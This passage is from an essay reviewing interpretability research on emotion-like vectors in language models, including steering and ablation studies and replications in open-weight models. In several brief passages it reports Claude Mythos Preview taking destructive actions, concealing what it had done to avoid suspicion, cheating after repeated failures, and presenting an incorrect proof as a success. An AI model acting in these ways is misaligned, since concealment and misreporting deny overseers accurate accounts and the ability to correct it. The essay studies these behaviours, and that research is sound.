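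Although the computation for each token has a fixed structure, a model can take longer over a decision by writing more tokens of reasoning before it acts. In a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that both positive and negative emotion vectors changed how much the model deliberated and how often it took destructive actions. Anthropic's interpretation was that negative emotions made the model stop and think. This resembles the halt that Gray and McNaughton attribute to anxiety, though nobody has shown that a conflict caused the model's pause.

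### Emotions or situations

In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) doubts that emotion is the right description of these results. Vectors for personality traits such as "perfectionist" had the same effect on Mythos Preview as vectors for negative emotions did. Peiris suggests that the model may represent features of its situation, such as how many options it has left, whether anyone is watching and whether it can undo an action. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector for desperation would partly match a representation of running out of options, even if the latter drove the behaviour.

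In one of Peiris's examples, the model could not complete a proof. The "desperate" vector rose while it tried and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented its incorrect result. Peiris finds this odd if the vectors represent emotions, because the model had achieved nothing. But people also feel relieved and pleased about proofs that turn out to be wrong, so the example fits both interpretations.

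Peiris also proposes a better test, which is to measure the emotion vectors in some episodes where the model concealed what it had done. Anthropic had already analysed these episodes using internal features that an algorithm found without starting from a list of emotions. Features connected with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active. If the emotion vectors did not change in the same episodes, something other than the emotions caused the concealment. In the episodes where the model cheated after repeated failures, researchers could also check whether features connected with cheating became active before the "desperate" vector did. If so, desperation would be an unlikely cause.

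One relevant measurement already exists, for a feature connected with unsafe and risky code. Its cosine similarity to the nearest emotion vectors is only about 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. A single emotion vector therefore captures less than 2% of the feature (0.13 squared), though several together could capture more.

Peiris's test would not settle whether a model is imitating humans, because the model could have learned either emotions or situations from human text. If Peiris is right, Chandaria and colleagues' argument would still hold, because a representation of running out of options is the sort of summary they say a general system needs. But their argument would give less support to the claim that the summary has to be an emotion.

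### Emotion vectors in other models

Other researchers have found similar vectors in open-weight models. They usually start with the two main ways the vectors differ. In Claude, these correlate with people's ratings of how pleasant and how arousing each emotion is, at 0.81 and 0.66 respectively.

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Correlations with pleasantness reached 0.76 and 0.83. Correlations with arousal depended on which model had written the stories, reaching 0.45 with one set and at most 0.21 with the other. The arousal correlations may therefore reflect the stories as much as the model that reads them.

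*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) followed Anthropic's method more closely, with 205,200 new stories. It used the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. The correlation with pleasantness was 0.72. The correlation with arousal was 0.67, but only with the full list of emotions and in the later layers, so Hollowell did not count the arousal result as a successful replication. Much of the pattern was already present in the numbers that the model assigns to each token before processing any context, where the correlation with pleasantness was 0.48.

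These results favour imitation as the origin of the vectors. A model can acquire the basic arrangement of emotions without having to carry out a task, and some of it is learned with the vocabulary. Anthropic's later training of Claude also fits this explanation, because it made "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active but largely preserved the overall pattern. However, a mechanism's origin does not determine its present use, and neither replication tested whether the vectors affect behaviour.

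*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that steering emotion vectors changed behaviour in models with as few as 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Models of that size can do very little compared with Claude, so having emotion vectors that influence behaviour is clearly not enough to make a model generally intelligent, although it might still be necessary.

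Sofroniew and colleagues also describe earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who traced the neurons and attention heads behind emotional expression and changed the emotional content of a model's output by intervening on them. This work describes the mechanism in more detail than the vectors do, but it concerns how emotional the writing is, and a model that only imitated people would also need such a mechanism.

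### Removing and adding emotion

If emotion-like states support general intelligence, removing them should make a model worse at many kinds of task. The nearest experiment, reported in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026), is much narrower. It tested two small Qwen models and eight emotions, including joy, anger and fear. The researchers removed the part of each model's activity that lay along the emotion directions. For example, if the activity were just two numbers and the first represented emotion, (3, 4) would become (0, 4).

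Any such change might harm a model, so the researchers also removed randomly chosen directions, matching the size of the disturbance. When the models judged whether tweets were positive or negative, removing emotion lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points more than the random removals did in the smaller model, and by 1.1 points more in the larger one. On sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points in each model and could have been due to chance.

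Removing information about emotion was almost bound to make the models worse at judging the tone of a tweet, and the drop in performance was strikingly small. The experiment does not show whether they would also have become worse at algebra, unfamiliar games or a week-long programming task. A broader test is feasible. Chandaria and colleagues describe a study by other researchers in which removing parts of language models that carry information jointly reduced performance much more than removing comparable parts. Nobody seems to have done the same with emotion vectors in a highly capable model.

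The most interesting outcome would be a model that could still solve puzzles but persisted too long with failing methods, because it would resemble Elliot. Researchers would need to interpret this result carefully, because the same vectors also represent other people's emotions, and removing them might damage the model's understanding of its instructions or of the people it worked for.

Adding emotion has had mixed results. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) adjusted how pleasant, aroused and in control a model's internal state was. They report that some settings improved its abilities and safety, and that more of an emotion was not always better. But they compared the best setting with a neutral one, and the best of many settings will often look better than it is by chance. If ten settings were equally good and each measurement had a typical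 random error of one point, the highest-scoring one would appear about 1.5 points better than it was.

Emotional language in a request need not put the model into any particular state. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) reports that emotional text placed before a task seldom changed accuracy much. In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) rewrote the problems themselves in emotional language while keeping all the quantities the same, and accuracy fell by 2 to 10 percentage points. Putting the problems back into neutral language recovered most of the loss. Emotional wording probably makes a problem harder to read, so the drop is weak evidence about whether emotion helps a model reason.

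### Whether the states compete

The thesis requires emotions to compete for control. "Desperate" and "calm" have opposite effects on Claude, but this alone does not show that they compete, because two states can have opposite effects without ever being active at the same time.

Some conflicts are difficult to represent because vectors for pleasant and unpleasant emotions tend to point in opposing directions, so they partly cancel when added. Suppose "joyful" and "sad" have a cosine similarity of −0.5. If the model's activity contains one unit of each, the reading for each emotion is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half what it would be alone. In Neal Miller's model, by contrast, a rat could be strongly drawn to the food and strongly afraid of it at the same spot.

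Several vectors can still be active at once. Descriptions of betrayal, for example, produced a more complicated pattern than simpler events did. But some of that activity may represent the user's feelings and some the reply the model is preparing, whereas the woman who is both angry with her friend and fond of him feels both emotions herself.

The closest parallel to her conflict came from a test of how Claude responds to people with false beliefs. Steering it towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made it agree too readily, while steering it away from them made it harsh. Sofroniew and colleagues think the ideal is warm, honest disagreement, which is Claude's equivalent of the quiet lunch. Without steering, Claude politely told a user that their paintings probably did not predict the future. It could have reached that answer by balancing opposing states, or by following the many examples of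 tactful disagreement in its training.

Researchers could run the mixed-emotion test on models as well as people, by steering a model with the "angry" and "loving" vectors together, with each alone, and with neither. If the combination produced useful ideas that neither vector produced alone, especially for problems unrelated to a quarrel, it would be the first direct evidence from a language model that conflict between emotions widens ability. If the two effects merely averaged out, the model would have something like emotions but not the conflict that matters to the thesis.

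### Minds without emotion concepts

Current language models have borrowed emotion concepts, so neither side can use them as a simple test case. Defenders of the thesis can argue that these models are general partly because they have functional equivalents of emotion. That argument requires evidence that the emotion vectors contribute to the models' generality, which the removal experiments have not provided. Critics who regard the vectors as only knowledge about people, like knowledge of hunger in a system that never eats, have to explain why this knowledge affects the model's own choices.

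A model that had never learned about human emotion would be more informative. Researchers could train one on mathematics, code and games, leaving out stories, conversations and frustrated code comments. They could then look for an internal signal that rose when an approach was failing and led the model to change its strategy. If they found one, the model could not have copied it from human characters, and Chandaria and colleagues would have much better evidence that general systems tend to develop such signals. The researchers could then remove the signal to see which abilities suffered.

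Researchers who trained a model on material without emotion would also need a second model trained on an equally narrow range of material that included emotion. Otherwise, if the first model had a limited range, they could not tell whether the cause was the lack of emotion or too little material to learn from.
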